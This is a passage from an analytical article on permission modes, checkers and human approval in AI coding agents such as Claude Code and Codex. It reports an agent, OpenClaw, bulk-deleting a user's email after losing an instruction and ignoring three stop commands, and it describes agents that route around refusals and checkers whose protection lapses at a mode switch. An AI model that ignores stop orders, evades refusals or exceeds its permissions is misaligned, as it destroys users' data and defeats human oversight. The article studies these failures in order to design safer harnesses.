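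Claude Code's record of mode changes has gaps. It omits the trigger for some changes, including those that a developer's program makes. When a keypress changes the mode, it records the key but not whether the user meant to press it. A session that starts in Auto because of the new default has not changed mode, so there is presumably no event to record. Manual mode appears in the log as `default`, which someone investigating an incident could easily take to mean Auto.

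## What happens to unfinished work and earlier permissions at a switch

A user who switches modes in the middle of a task rarely finds the agent idle. Suppose an agent in Auto mode is upgrading the online shop's payment library, and at one moment the session contains the following:

- A script that converts the order database to a new format is running.
- The permission checker is reviewing a second call, which would restart the test server.
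- A subagent is rewriting the tests.
- A message from the user, "then clear out the old payment code", is waiting for the agent to finish its current step.
- The user's settings allow every shell command, allow `npm test` (which runs the project's tests) and deny `git push`. The user has also typed "don't touch the customer table".

The user now switches from Auto to Manual, and later switches back. The new mode clearly governs calls the agent hasn't made yet, but everything on this list was started or permitted under the old mode. The table proposes what a harness should do with each item. Current products do only some of this.

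| Item | Auto to Manual (tightening) | Manual to Auto (loosening) |
|---|---|---|
| Running command | It continues, but the harness names it and offers to stop it | It continues under the limits it started with |
| Call awaiting a decision | The harness drops the checker's review and asks the user | The harness withdraws its question and sends the call through Auto mode's checks |
| Subagent | Its next action needs approval as in Manual | The checker reviews its task before it gets more authority |
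| Queued message | The harness delivers it | The harness shows it to the user again before delivering it |
| Saved permissions | Very broad allow rules stay suspended until the user confirms them; prohibitions hold | The harness suspends very broad allow rules; prohibitions hold |

### A call that is waiting for a decision

The user can switch modes before the checker returns a verdict. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then discards any verdict that the new mode would not have requested and asks the user instead. If the new mode is Don't Ask, it denies the call. So after the switch to Manual, the user gets a prompt about restarting the server even if the checker approves the restart half a second later.

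The rule also applies when the user switches to a looser mode. Bypass mode doesn't use the checker, so if the user goes from Auto to Bypass during a review, Claude Code should still ask about that call, though it would run an identical call without asking a moment later. This can add an unnecessary prompt, but without the rule, a badly timed keypress could let through a command that the checker was about to block.

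A switch from Auto to Plan is harder to handle. Plan mode also sends shell commands to the checker when Auto mode is available, so Claude Code presumably keeps a verdict requested before the switch. But the checker reached that verdict while the agent was free to change files. It could approve a script that rewrites source code, and the script could start just after the user asked for planning only. A harness could avoid this by tying each verdict to the mode in which it requested the review, and asking again after any switch. This would take one more model call. Similarly, Claude Code can already deny a tool call if a user's script alters it after Anthropic's server has reviewed it.

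If the user switches from Manual to Auto while an approval prompt is waiting for their decision, the harness has to handle the open prompt. Joshi recommends giving each approval request its own identifier, because a harness that only tracks "the current request" can apply an answer to a request the person never saw. In Joshi's design, a stop also withdraws every open request, so that a late click on "Allow" has no effect, and the harness tells the model that nobody refused. Without that message, the model may mistake the closed prompt for a refusal and look for another way to do the same thing. The same approach would work at a switch.

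OpenAI tells Codex users to switch to read-only mode with the `/permissions` command, but its guide gives no rule for a request already waiting when they switch.

### Permissions the user saved earlier

In Auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code without review. These include rules that allow every shell command, every Python command, a package manager's run commands, or starting subagents. Narrow rules, such as the one for `npm test`, stay in force. If the broad rules stayed too, the checker would review hardly any of this user's shell commands.

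Claude Code restores the broad rules when the session leaves Auto. When the shop's user switches to Manual, the rule allowing all shell commands applies again, so nearly any shell command runs without a prompt. In Auto, the checker would have reviewed most of them. Someone who presses Shift+Tab because the agent is doing something alarming therefore gets prompts for file edits but no review of shell commands, which can do more damage.

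This is consistent, since the user wrote the rule and Manual mode would have followed it from the start of the session. But the status bar shows "manual mode on" with or without such a rule, and a user who allowed everything months ago to get through one afternoon is unlikely to remember it when rushed. The tool could keep the rule suspended until the user confirms it, which would add one prompt. Even a line naming the restored rules would help.

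Auto mode itself can be harder to restore. If an app built on Claude Code changes the session to a model that Auto mode doesn't support, the session drops to Manual. According to Anthropic, it stays there even after the app changes the model back, until the app explicitly asks for Auto again. By contrast, when repeated blocks pause Auto mode, it resumes when the user approves the action that Claude Code asks about. The user is probably thinking about one command and may not realise that approving it also ends the pause.

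When the agent in Claude Code first tries to read a file outside the working directory, the user can choose to block such reads from then on. Claude Code saves the block in the user's settings, so it applies in every mode and every later session. If the user answers "ask again next time" instead, Claude Code saves nothing.

Deny rules are simpler because Claude Code checks them before it checks the mode, so the rule against `git push` stays in force through both switches. Joshi recommends this order for every harness. Joshi also lists as a failure an old "always allow" that overrides a newer prohibition, which can easily happen if a harness checks saved approvals first.

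### Subagents already at work

In Auto mode, Claude Code ignores any permission mode set in a subagent's definition. The checker reviews the subagent's task before it starts, then its actions under the same rules as the main agent's, and finally its work and report. If the checker flags a problem in the final review, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top.

A subagent takes the main session's mode if that mode is Plan, Accept Edits, Auto or Bypass. If the main session is in Manual or Don't Ask, the subagent runs in the mode its definition names, except that Claude Code never grants Bypass this way and grants Auto only where Auto is available. So if the definition of the shop's test-writing subagent names Accept Edits, then in Manual mode the subagent can change files without asking, while the main agent needs approval for each edit. That may suit a user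 who trusts the subagent, but it would surprise someone who had switched to Manual to see every change.

These rules determine how a subagent gets its mode, but they don't cover a subagent that is halfway through its task when the main session switches. If a harness fixes the mode when the subagent starts, the subagent will keep running in Auto while the screen shows Manual. A user who doesn't know how a product handles this should stop the subagents before relying on Manual. Joshi's rule is that stopping the main agent must also stop its subagents, though a command that a subagent started earlier may keep running.

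A subagent that started in Manual never had its task reviewed by the checker, so a harness should run that review before moving the subagent to Auto.

### Messages written before the switch

Joshi describes two main ways to handle a message that arrives while the agent is working. The harness can keep it for the next turn, or add it to the current turn at the next step. Either way, the message should reach the model exactly once and survive a restart.

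Switching modes can also change the effect of a queued message. A user who types "then clear out the old payment code" in Manual mode expects to approve each deletion. If the session is in Auto by the time the model reads the message, many of the resulting edits will go ahead without the user's review. A harness could store the mode with each queued message and, if the new mode is looser, show the user the message again before delivering it. If the new mode is stricter, the harness can deliver the message without this check, since the user will probably only have to answer an extra question.

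According to Claude Code's documentation, a session in Bypass mode by default holds messages from the user's other sessions until the user approves them, unless the sending session is also bypassing prompts. When the user leaves Bypass, Claude Code rechecks the held messages and delivers any that its rules now allow. Switching to a stricter mode can therefore release a message that was still waiting for approval. That is reasonable if the new mode asks before the agent acts on the message, but Manual mode would ask about very little if a rule allowing all shell commands were still in force.

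### Resuming a session

A user who resumes a session the next day is more likely to have forgotten its mode, and the harness may not restore everything. Anthropic's *Claude Code docs map* lists a topic on flags the user has to pass again when resuming, and another on the permission mode. Reading the status bar before typing anything is therefore worthwhile.

According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, a background session that started in Bypass mode keeps that mode when its supervising program restarts it. This suits an overnight job in a container, which would otherwise stall, but the agent also regains nearly full authority after a crash without anyone granting it again.

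When a client asks to resume a Codex conversation that is still running, the settings in the request may not take effect. Under a code change in OpenAI's *codex-rs*, Codex rejoins the conversation even if those settings differ from the current ones, and only warns about the mismatch. If the client requested a read-only sandbox, the agent would apparently keep its existing write access, and a user who missed the warning would wrongly think the agent could only read files. Refusing to rejoin would be stricter, but it would stop the user from watching a job that is running anyway. Codex could instead rejoin and show the settings in force.

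*Approval requests and sandbox policies*, the documentation for a third-party Codex toolkit, describes settings that apply to later turns of a conversation and overrides for a single turn. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing back control, which can include dozens of commands. A change to these settings would presumably take effect only on the next turn, so a program that needs to restrain the agent sooner has to interrupt the current turn.

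After a crash, it may be unclear whether the last command finished. Joshi's solution is to record the outcome as unknown and tell the model to check before repeating the command. Running the shop's database conversion twice could do more harm than the crash did. Joshi also lists two ways a restart can misrepresent the user's wishes. A leftover crash marker can make the harness continue work that the user deliberately stopped, although Joshi marks this as believed rather than tested. As the program exits, it can also answer an open approval request with "cancel", which the harness then treats as the user's refusal.

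### Limits that exist only in the conversation

If a user writes "Don't touch the customer table" in the conversation, the checker in Auto mode treats the instruction as binding until the user lifts it in a later message. The instruction isn't in any settings file, so the checker rereads the conversation for each check to find it. Switching modes can end this protection because some modes don't use the checker.

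Switching from Auto to Accept Edits can weaken a limit the user set earlier. Suppose the user has typed "don't delete the test fixtures" (sample data for the tests). In Auto, a command to delete them goes to the checker, which can read the instruction and block the command. In Accept Edits, the delete command `rm` runs inside the working directory without the user's approval, so only the model's memory of the instruction protects the fixtures. The user may think the switch tightens control, because Accept Edits is stricter than Auto about most shell commands.

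Compaction can remove an earlier instruction from the agent's context, while a deny rule survives both compaction and a mode switch. But deny rules match particular tools, commands and paths, so they can't express "don't touch the customer table", because any script might open the database. Giving the agent a database account that can't write to that table would enforce the limit even if the model forgets the instruction.

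In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported losing a limit in this way (quoted in Willison, 2026). She was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions from her phone. She had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost the instruction during it.

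The agent then began deleting mail in bulk. One of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". It continued, so she ran to the computer to stop it there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

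Yue's explanation is plausible, but the posts that Willison quotes don't include the compaction summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to be proactive. Yue said in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had deleted all such instructions she could find beforehand, but might have missed something.

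If she was right, the model began acting as though it were in a looser mode, while the software's settings stayed the same. The software had allowed the agent to delete mail all along, and only the typed instruction made it wait. Losing that instruction had the same effect as switching to a looser mode, but there was no keypress to record and nothing to change on a display. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so testing on it gave false reassurance.

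Joshi recommends that a harness keep the user's typed messages word for word during compaction, up to a size limit, and reload standing rules from their files. This would probably have kept Yue's instruction, but the method has gaps. A single huge paste can use up the size limit, and a decision the user made by clicking an option may disappear because the harness stored it as a tool result. A mail account with permission to read but not delete would have protected the inbox even after the instruction was lost.

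### When a tightening switch takes effect

The screenshot doesn't show whether Yue's messages waited in a queue behind the work they were meant to stop, or whether the model read them and carried on. Either way, a stop sent as an ordinary message works only if the model obeys it. Joshi recommends sending a stop as a separate kind of request that skips the queue, and having the harness check for it before every tool call and every request to the model.

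A system for running chemistry experiments shows how separate controls can divide this work. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describe an agent in a *self-driving laboratory*, where software chooses and carries out experiments. The agent decides which samples an instrument should analyse next. Each analysis is called an injection. The researcher approves a set of limits for the whole series and has three ways to restrain the agent during it:

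- **The execution toggle** withdraws the agent's permission to act. It takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything.
- **The Stop control** cancels whatever the agent is doing in its current turn. The researcher can then abandon the series.
- **The emergency stop** withdraws permission, refuses all later submissions, and keeps new results from waking the agent until somebody releases it.

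None of the three interrupts an injection already running on the instrument. Stopping partway would presumably waste the sample, and an unwanted measurement does little harm.

There is little evidence that these controls work. During the real experiment, the software blocked one injection that the agent tried to submit before the researcher had turned execution on. This tested the toggle only at the start of a session, not in the middle of one. Liu and colleagues did not use Stop or the emergency stop during the experiment.

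The stated rules also cover running injections and later submissions but not the runs already waiting in the instrument's queue, which can number up to 20. A full queue would take five hours at 15 minutes per run, the figure used in the laboratory's simulations. The agent once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, so a stop could easily come when the queue is long. A laboratory needs to decide beforehand whether a stop also empties the queue.

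Loosening the limits was less orderly, because the interface had no way to amend them once they were approved. About 20 minutes after approving them, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured, which meant raising the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The new number went straight into the experiment's record. The researcher wanted the change and it did no damage, but it bypassed the approval step that was supposed to set the limits. If a harness lets people loosen a permission during the work, it should send the change through the same approval as the original.

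Coding agents have the same division between starting an action and interrupting one. A permission mode determines whether a command may start, so changing the mode doesn't affect a command that is already running. Changing the sandbox mode doesn't help much either. On a Mac, Codex launches each command inside an operating-system profile that matches the chosen sandbox mode. If the user switches to read-only, a running command presumably keeps the write access it started with, and the new profile applies only to later commands.

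For the shop's user, pressing Shift+Tab therefore prevents further unapproved edits but doesn't stop the database conversion. Stopping the conversion takes a separate action, which can also fail. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in Crewroom, the harness on which the catalogue is based. Crewroom immediately reported that the command had been aborted, but the command still finished and made its change. This happened in all three trials, in the version of Crewroom that runs a single request and exits. In another test, Crewroom reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command still finished and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

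A reliable stop has to end the command and every process it started, then confirm that none is still running. If the command has already sent a request to a remote server, such as to deploy the shop's new version, ending the command locally may not stop the server from carrying out the request.

Harnesses shouldn't kill running commands every time the user switches to a stricter mode, because interrupting a command can do more harm than letting it finish. If a script converting a shop's orders to a new format stops halfway, some orders may be in the old format and some in the new, unless the script can undo partial work. The user may also have switched to Manual only to watch the next step more closely. If the harness shows which command is running and offers to stop it, the decision stays with the user, who knows what the command does.

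Once the command has stopped, the harness should report the result to the model accurately. Joshi distinguishes between commands that never ran, commands that didn't finish, and requests that somebody refused. If the harness reports the halted conversion as "denied", the model may act as if the database is untouched and restart the conversion from the beginning.

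## Handing control back to a person

A user can take back control by stopping the agent. Control can also return without the user asking for it, when the agent stops with a question or when the harness pauses automatic approval and starts prompting for approval again. The user then has to make a decision about work they may not have looked at for an hour.

### How a decision gets back to the user

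Users usually interrupt an agent because they have seen something they dislike or know something the agent doesn't. The model decides when to ask a question, so it has to recognise that it is unsure. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Auto mode nudges the model to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, although the model still asks when the user's prompt explicitly relies on it asking.

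The harness triggers a *fallback* by counting blocked actions, so neither the user nor the model has to notice a problem. Claude Code pauses Auto mode after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, until the user approves the action in question. The limit of three catches an agent that keeps attempting something forbidden, and the limit of twenty catches one whose blocked attempts are scattered among permitted actions. Users can't change either limit. Within a session, the total resets only when it reaches twenty.

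After repeated denials, Codex ends the turn and the agent stops, while Claude Code asks the user whether to approve the action. Answering a yes-or-no question is quicker than dealing with a stopped agent, but it is also easier to get wrong. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the checker lacks information about the user's infrastructure. If so, most of these prompts concern harmless actions, and users who learn this will tend to approve the dangerous ones too.

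### A prompt that nobody is there to answer

If nobody is there to answer a fallback prompt and the harness waits for an answer, the job stalls until someone responds. When a script runs Claude Code with no way to prompt anyone, the agent keeps working after it reaches either limit, and the blocked action still doesn't run. Don't Ask mode also denies the tool that the model uses to ask the user questions, so the session never waits.

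In Auto and Bypass modes, when Claude Code asks the user whether to delete a critical path, such as the home folder, the prompt has a two-minute countdown. If the countdown runs out, Claude Code denies the command and tells the model what to do instead. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three such prompts have expired, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message.

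Joshi would have the harness mark each turn as *watched* or *unwatched* before any approval prompt appears. A turn counts as watched only if a message that started it is marked as coming from the person. In an unwatched turn, the harness immediately refuses everything that would need approval and tells the model that nobody is present. Marking the whole conversation would be simpler, but then a message typed at six in the evening would make a scheduled task at midnight count as watched.

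Joshi labels this rule as believed, not tested. The mark records who started a turn, not whether they stayed, so someone who starts a two-hour job and goes to lunch still counts as watching it. A countdown covers that case, but it conflicts with another of Joshi's rules, that a harness should never answer an approval request itself. Joshi's alternative is to wait indefinitely and send one reminder.

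The countdown seems the better choice for deleting a home folder. A wrong denial only delays the command, since the user can still run it later. Joshi warns that models look for a way round a refusal when its text doesn't explain who refused or that nobody was there, so the harness should tell the model that nobody answered.

### How often people interrupt and approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, before Auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

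Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when needed. This is plausible, since someone who sees no approval prompts can correct the agent only by interrupting it. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and at the time everyone started with manual approval by default.

People interrupt agents for different reasons, so a higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that they catch mistakes in time. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Some people interrupted because they had all the help they needed.

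The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most often, it asked the user to choose between approaches. Only 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary.

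In Anthropic's data from August 2026, users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of plans. Many had also arranged to see fewer prompts. About half of active terminal users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in Bypass mode.

The 97 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show *approval fatigue*, in which people give each request less attention as requests pile up, though it is often taken as a sign of it. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 of them. To find out whether people are reading the prompts, researchers have to slip in one that people ought to refuse.

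### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to Auto mode's permission checker.

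The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the checker stopped 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

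A person appears to add little as a second check, judging by the second column. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 percent of all dangerous commands.

The first column matters more for fallbacks, because a fallback prompt concerns an action the checker has blocked. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands in that column, or 85 percent. They didn't know that a checker had objected. Telling them might have made them more careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

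Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but people who click fastest also see the most prompts, so part of the drop could reflect a change in who was still being tested. Anthropic doesn't mention whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared.

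The 13.6 percent may well not apply to ordinary users, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also sells the product and published the result to support its new default. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and a checker that blocked every command would score 100 percent. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89 percent may not hold for actions of unclear scope.

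A difference in vigilance is unlikely to explain the gap, because people working on their own projects would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the checker.

Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in Auto mode. But users choose their mode, and those who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work.

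### What practitioners say about their own attention

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, nearly half said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

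Three-quarters of the practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. Practitioners may be more careful with their own machines, or they may be describing how they behave when they notice what a request contains.

The interviews suggest how people stop paying attention to approval requests. One person had stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to meet a deadline. A third objected that constant approval defeats the purpose of a fast agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues conclude that a harness shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants, since people also click "allow" because they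 are tired or in a hurry. This is a problem for any product that uses past approvals to learn when to stop asking.

Writing rules in advance may not spare people the fatigue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways for people to supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions: approving each action, letting a model handle some of them, and writing four standing rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that, among the 113 participants, the written rules stopped fewer actions that went beyond the task than either of the other methods. People set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the decisions back to them during the work, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions themselves.

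Refusing a request can also achieve less than the user expects. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. An agent that finds a safer method after a refusal is working correctly, but the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach and can't specify that with a "deny" button.

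### Questions and plans get more thought

People seem to engage more when the agent asks them a question they can't answer with a yes. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 spreadsheet users one task with an agent that planned first and one with an agent that started work immediately. The planning agent asked 99 questions, and participants directly answered 88 of them. With the planning agent, 14 percent of participants' requirements came up only after it had edited the spreadsheet, compared with over 41 percent with the agent that started immediately.

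Participants were less active once they saw a plan. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first one, and the finished spreadsheets were much the same with both agents. They nevertheless preferred planning and felt more in control. Fourteen praised being able to edit the plan directly, but only two did so. Kumar and colleagues count that sense of control as a benefit in itself. It probably is for a spreadsheet of household expenses, but when an agent can delete files, a user who feels in control without checking anything is at more risk than one who knows they haven't checked.

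Ten out of 24 is about 42 percent, close to the 39 percent of plans that Claude Code users reject. Anthropic presents its figure as a sign of scrutiny, whereas Kumar and colleagues treat theirs as low. Both can be right, because people often send back a plan for reasons other than an error. A Claude Code user who wants one more step can edit the plan directly or choose "No, keep planning" and ask for the change, which presumably counts as a rejection. The gap in rejection rates between plans and permission requests therefore shows that people have more to say about plans, but not how well they would spot a dangerous step.

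### Drivers taking over from automated cars

Researchers have studied how machines hand control back to people most closely in partly automated cars, where the driver has to take over when the automation reaches its limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a hazard, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

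Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer to take back control. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. In a handful of studies, they responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual alert alone.

These figures measure how soon drivers acted but not how well they responded. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, make this point in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) and add that averages hide the much slower drivers who have the collisions. An undated review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, links faster takeovers to harsher braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and somewhat more crashes. Emergencies may explain some of this link because they force quick reactions and are dangerous anyway.

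The response times measured in drivers don't carry over to coding agents, because a harness can hold an action for as long as the user needs. But a quick response is poor evidence of understanding in either setting. A user can approve a command even faster than a driver can grab the wheel, and with as little idea of what is going on. The results on alerts are also useful, because a terminal prompt is purely visual and the user will miss it while looking at another window. A fallback should therefore also make a sound.

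### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why a person who takes over from a machine is badly placed to do so. It deals mainly with industrial plants, where automatic controls ran the process and an operator stood by in case of trouble. Designers automated whatever they could, often because they thought people were unreliable, and left the operator with the tasks they didn't know how to automate, which tended to be the hard ones.

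Standing by while automation runs a process makes an operator worse at taking over, because skills fade without use. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process, and building one takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Operators also couldn't keep up by watching. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log didn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a user who approves fifty prompts in a row can do so without noticing what is in them.

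Auto mode reproduces the arrangement that Bainbridge criticised. The checker handles the easy decisions, and the fallback passes the ones the checker wouldn't approve to a user who hasn't followed the work and has had little recent practice at judging commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so it relies on human review where a mistake would do the most harm. This may be consistent with its own experiment, because someone who sets out to review one important change is doing something different from a tester clicking through routine prompts. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing people fewer prompts won't by itself make them attentive.

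Bainbridge's argument is less discouraging for agents in one respect. She saw automatic shutdown as an easy solution for any process that can be shut down simply and cheaply. The hard cases were processes that somebody has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A coding agent can usually stop between actions. Its user can then take the quarter of an hour that a plant operator needed to catch up, provided that no half-finished command is still running and the harness supplies the necessary information.

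### What a hand-back message should contain

Suppose the agent has been upgrading the online shop's payment library in Auto mode, and the checker has blocked three actions in a row. The last was an attempt to delete a folder of old receipts. The table shows what the fallback message could contain.

| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Why the agent stopped | Auto mode is paused after three blocked actions. The checker blocked this one as an irreversible deletion. |
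| The exact action | Delete the folder `receipts/2024`. This has not happened. |
| What it would change | The folder holds 1,940 files. None are in git, and there is no known backup. |
| Where the work stands | The new library is installed. Three of 41 tests fail. No command is running. |
| The choices | Delete the folder and stay in Manual mode; delete it and resume Auto mode; keep this folder; keep all customer records. |
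| If nobody answers | The folder stays, and the agent waits. |

The harness should write the first three parts. Joshi wants an approval request to show the harness's reason before the model's explanation, because a model can describe a dangerous command calmly. The harness can also count the files and check git without relying on the model. Only the summary of progress needs the model, and the harness can still list the commands that are running.

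Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how the user can undo an action, since practitioners already base their decisions on that. A deletion that git can reverse needs less thought than this one. They also want people to be able to refuse either a single action or a whole approach, as the last two choices in the table allow. A refusal that covers all customer records should be enforced with a deny rule or tighter file access where possible.

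Asking separately whether to approve the blocked action and whether to return to Auto mode adds a choice, but it lets a person approve one deletion without also deciding how closely to supervise the agent for the next hour.

A requested action can be harmless by itself but dangerous in combination with earlier ones. For example, an agent might safely copy customer records into a temporary folder or upload that folder, but not both. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens, one of which addresses this by linking the request to the agent's earlier actions and showing their combined consequence. In such cases, the message should name the earlier step.

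The handover message has to stay short. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42 percent of respondents sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. But 58 percent wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. A message of about six lines with a link to the full log would serve both needs.

For irreversible actions, the harness could ask the user a question, such as which folders to delete, instead of offering a yes-or-no choice. Participants in the spreadsheet study answered most such questions, and a user can't name the right folder without thinking about it. Answering takes longer than clicking, so this approach suits only rare decisions.

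## What an agent should do when its mode is unclear

The harness returns a decision to the user when it has blocked too many actions. This safeguard doesn't trigger if the agent misjudges its authority and nothing blocks its actions. The model then has to notice that it isn't sure what it may do, and choose whether to act, ask or do something safer.

### Three kinds of doubt

An agent can be unsure which mode it is in. In April, for example, after a Cursor user rejected a mode switch, the model received contradictory messages about whether the session was in Agent mode. The harness tracks the current mode, so a reliable way for the agent to look it up would usually resolve this kind of uncertainty.

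An agent can also know its current mode but not know whether a message changes it. Baumgarten wrote "let's use it" about a heading for his plan, and the agent took this as an order to carry out the plan. No setting could have resolved the ambiguity, because the right reading depended on what he meant.

Even when an agent knows its mode, it may not know what the mode covers. Suppose a user in Auto mode asks the agent to delete the old experiment files from a range of tickets, and some of the files belong to a colleague. Auto mode removes the routine prompts, but it doesn't establish whose files the user meant.

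### Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of a mistake

One way to decide is to compare expected costs. Let p be the probability that the user has authorised the action, H the harm if they haven't, and c the cost of asking, with both costs in minutes of somebody's time. Acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p)H. If the user always answers correctly, asking costs c. The agent should therefore act unasked only if

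(1 − p)H < c

Real users don't always answer correctly. If they catch only a share q of the bad actions they are asked about, asking costs c and still leaves (1 − p)(1 − q)H of expected harm. The agent should then act unasked only if

(1 − p)qH < c

The table uses p = 0.95 and c = 1 minute. In the last two columns, q is 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped.

| Harm if unauthorised | Harm that asking prevents, attentive user | Decision | Harm that asking prevents, q = 0.136 | Decision |
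|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.25 minutes | Act | 0.03 minutes | Act |
| 100 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask | 0.68 minutes | Act |
| 2,000 minutes | 100 minutes | Ask | 13.6 minutes | Ask |

Asking is worthwhile once the possible harm exceeds 20 minutes if the user is attentive, or about 147 minutes if the user is inattentive. The higher threshold reverses the answer in the middle row.

The formula compares only two options, and its result seems perverse because the people who read least would get the agent that asks least. The agent has other options. It can make a backup first, which reduces H, or ask in a way that is harder to approve by reflex, which raises q. In the middle row, asking becomes worthwhile again once the user catches more than 20 percent of bad actions. The testers' 13.6 percent catch rate comes from commands hidden among routine prompts, so it may be too low for a rare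 question about the agent's authority.

The value of p is harder to defend. In the bottom row, the agent would have to be more than 99.95 percent sure to skip the question, even with an attentive user. It would need to distinguish that level of confidence from 99 percent, and a model that has misread its mode has probably misjudged p as well.

The delay caused by asking also depends on who is available to answer. If the user is asleep and the job would stall for eight hours, c is 480 minutes. Under the rule, the agent may then take a one-in-twenty chance of destroying 2,000 minutes of work, because the expected loss is only 100 minutes. In the experiment files example, the colleague would bear that loss while the user saved the time.

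### Authority that somebody has to grant

On the other view, an expected benefit doesn't give an agent authority to act, however large the benefit is. Sharma and Grossman (2026) apply this principle in *AC4A*, a permission system for cases where an agent does more than the user asked, such as buying a flight when asked to find a good one, or deleting existing events when asked to find room in a calendar. AC4A intercepts each call and lets it through only if the user has granted the permissions it needs.

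Each permission allows an action on a resource, such as reading October's events. A calendar can treat creating events as a separate action from changing or deleting them, so an agent with permission only to read and create events couldn't delete a meeting to make room for another. The permission check doesn't depend on how confident the agent is about what the user wants.

Sharma and Grossman state that the system can ensure only that the agent stays within its permissions, not that it does the right thing. An agent allowed to change October's events can still delete the wrong one. Explicit permissions therefore limit the damage but leave some doubt about what the user wants within those limits.

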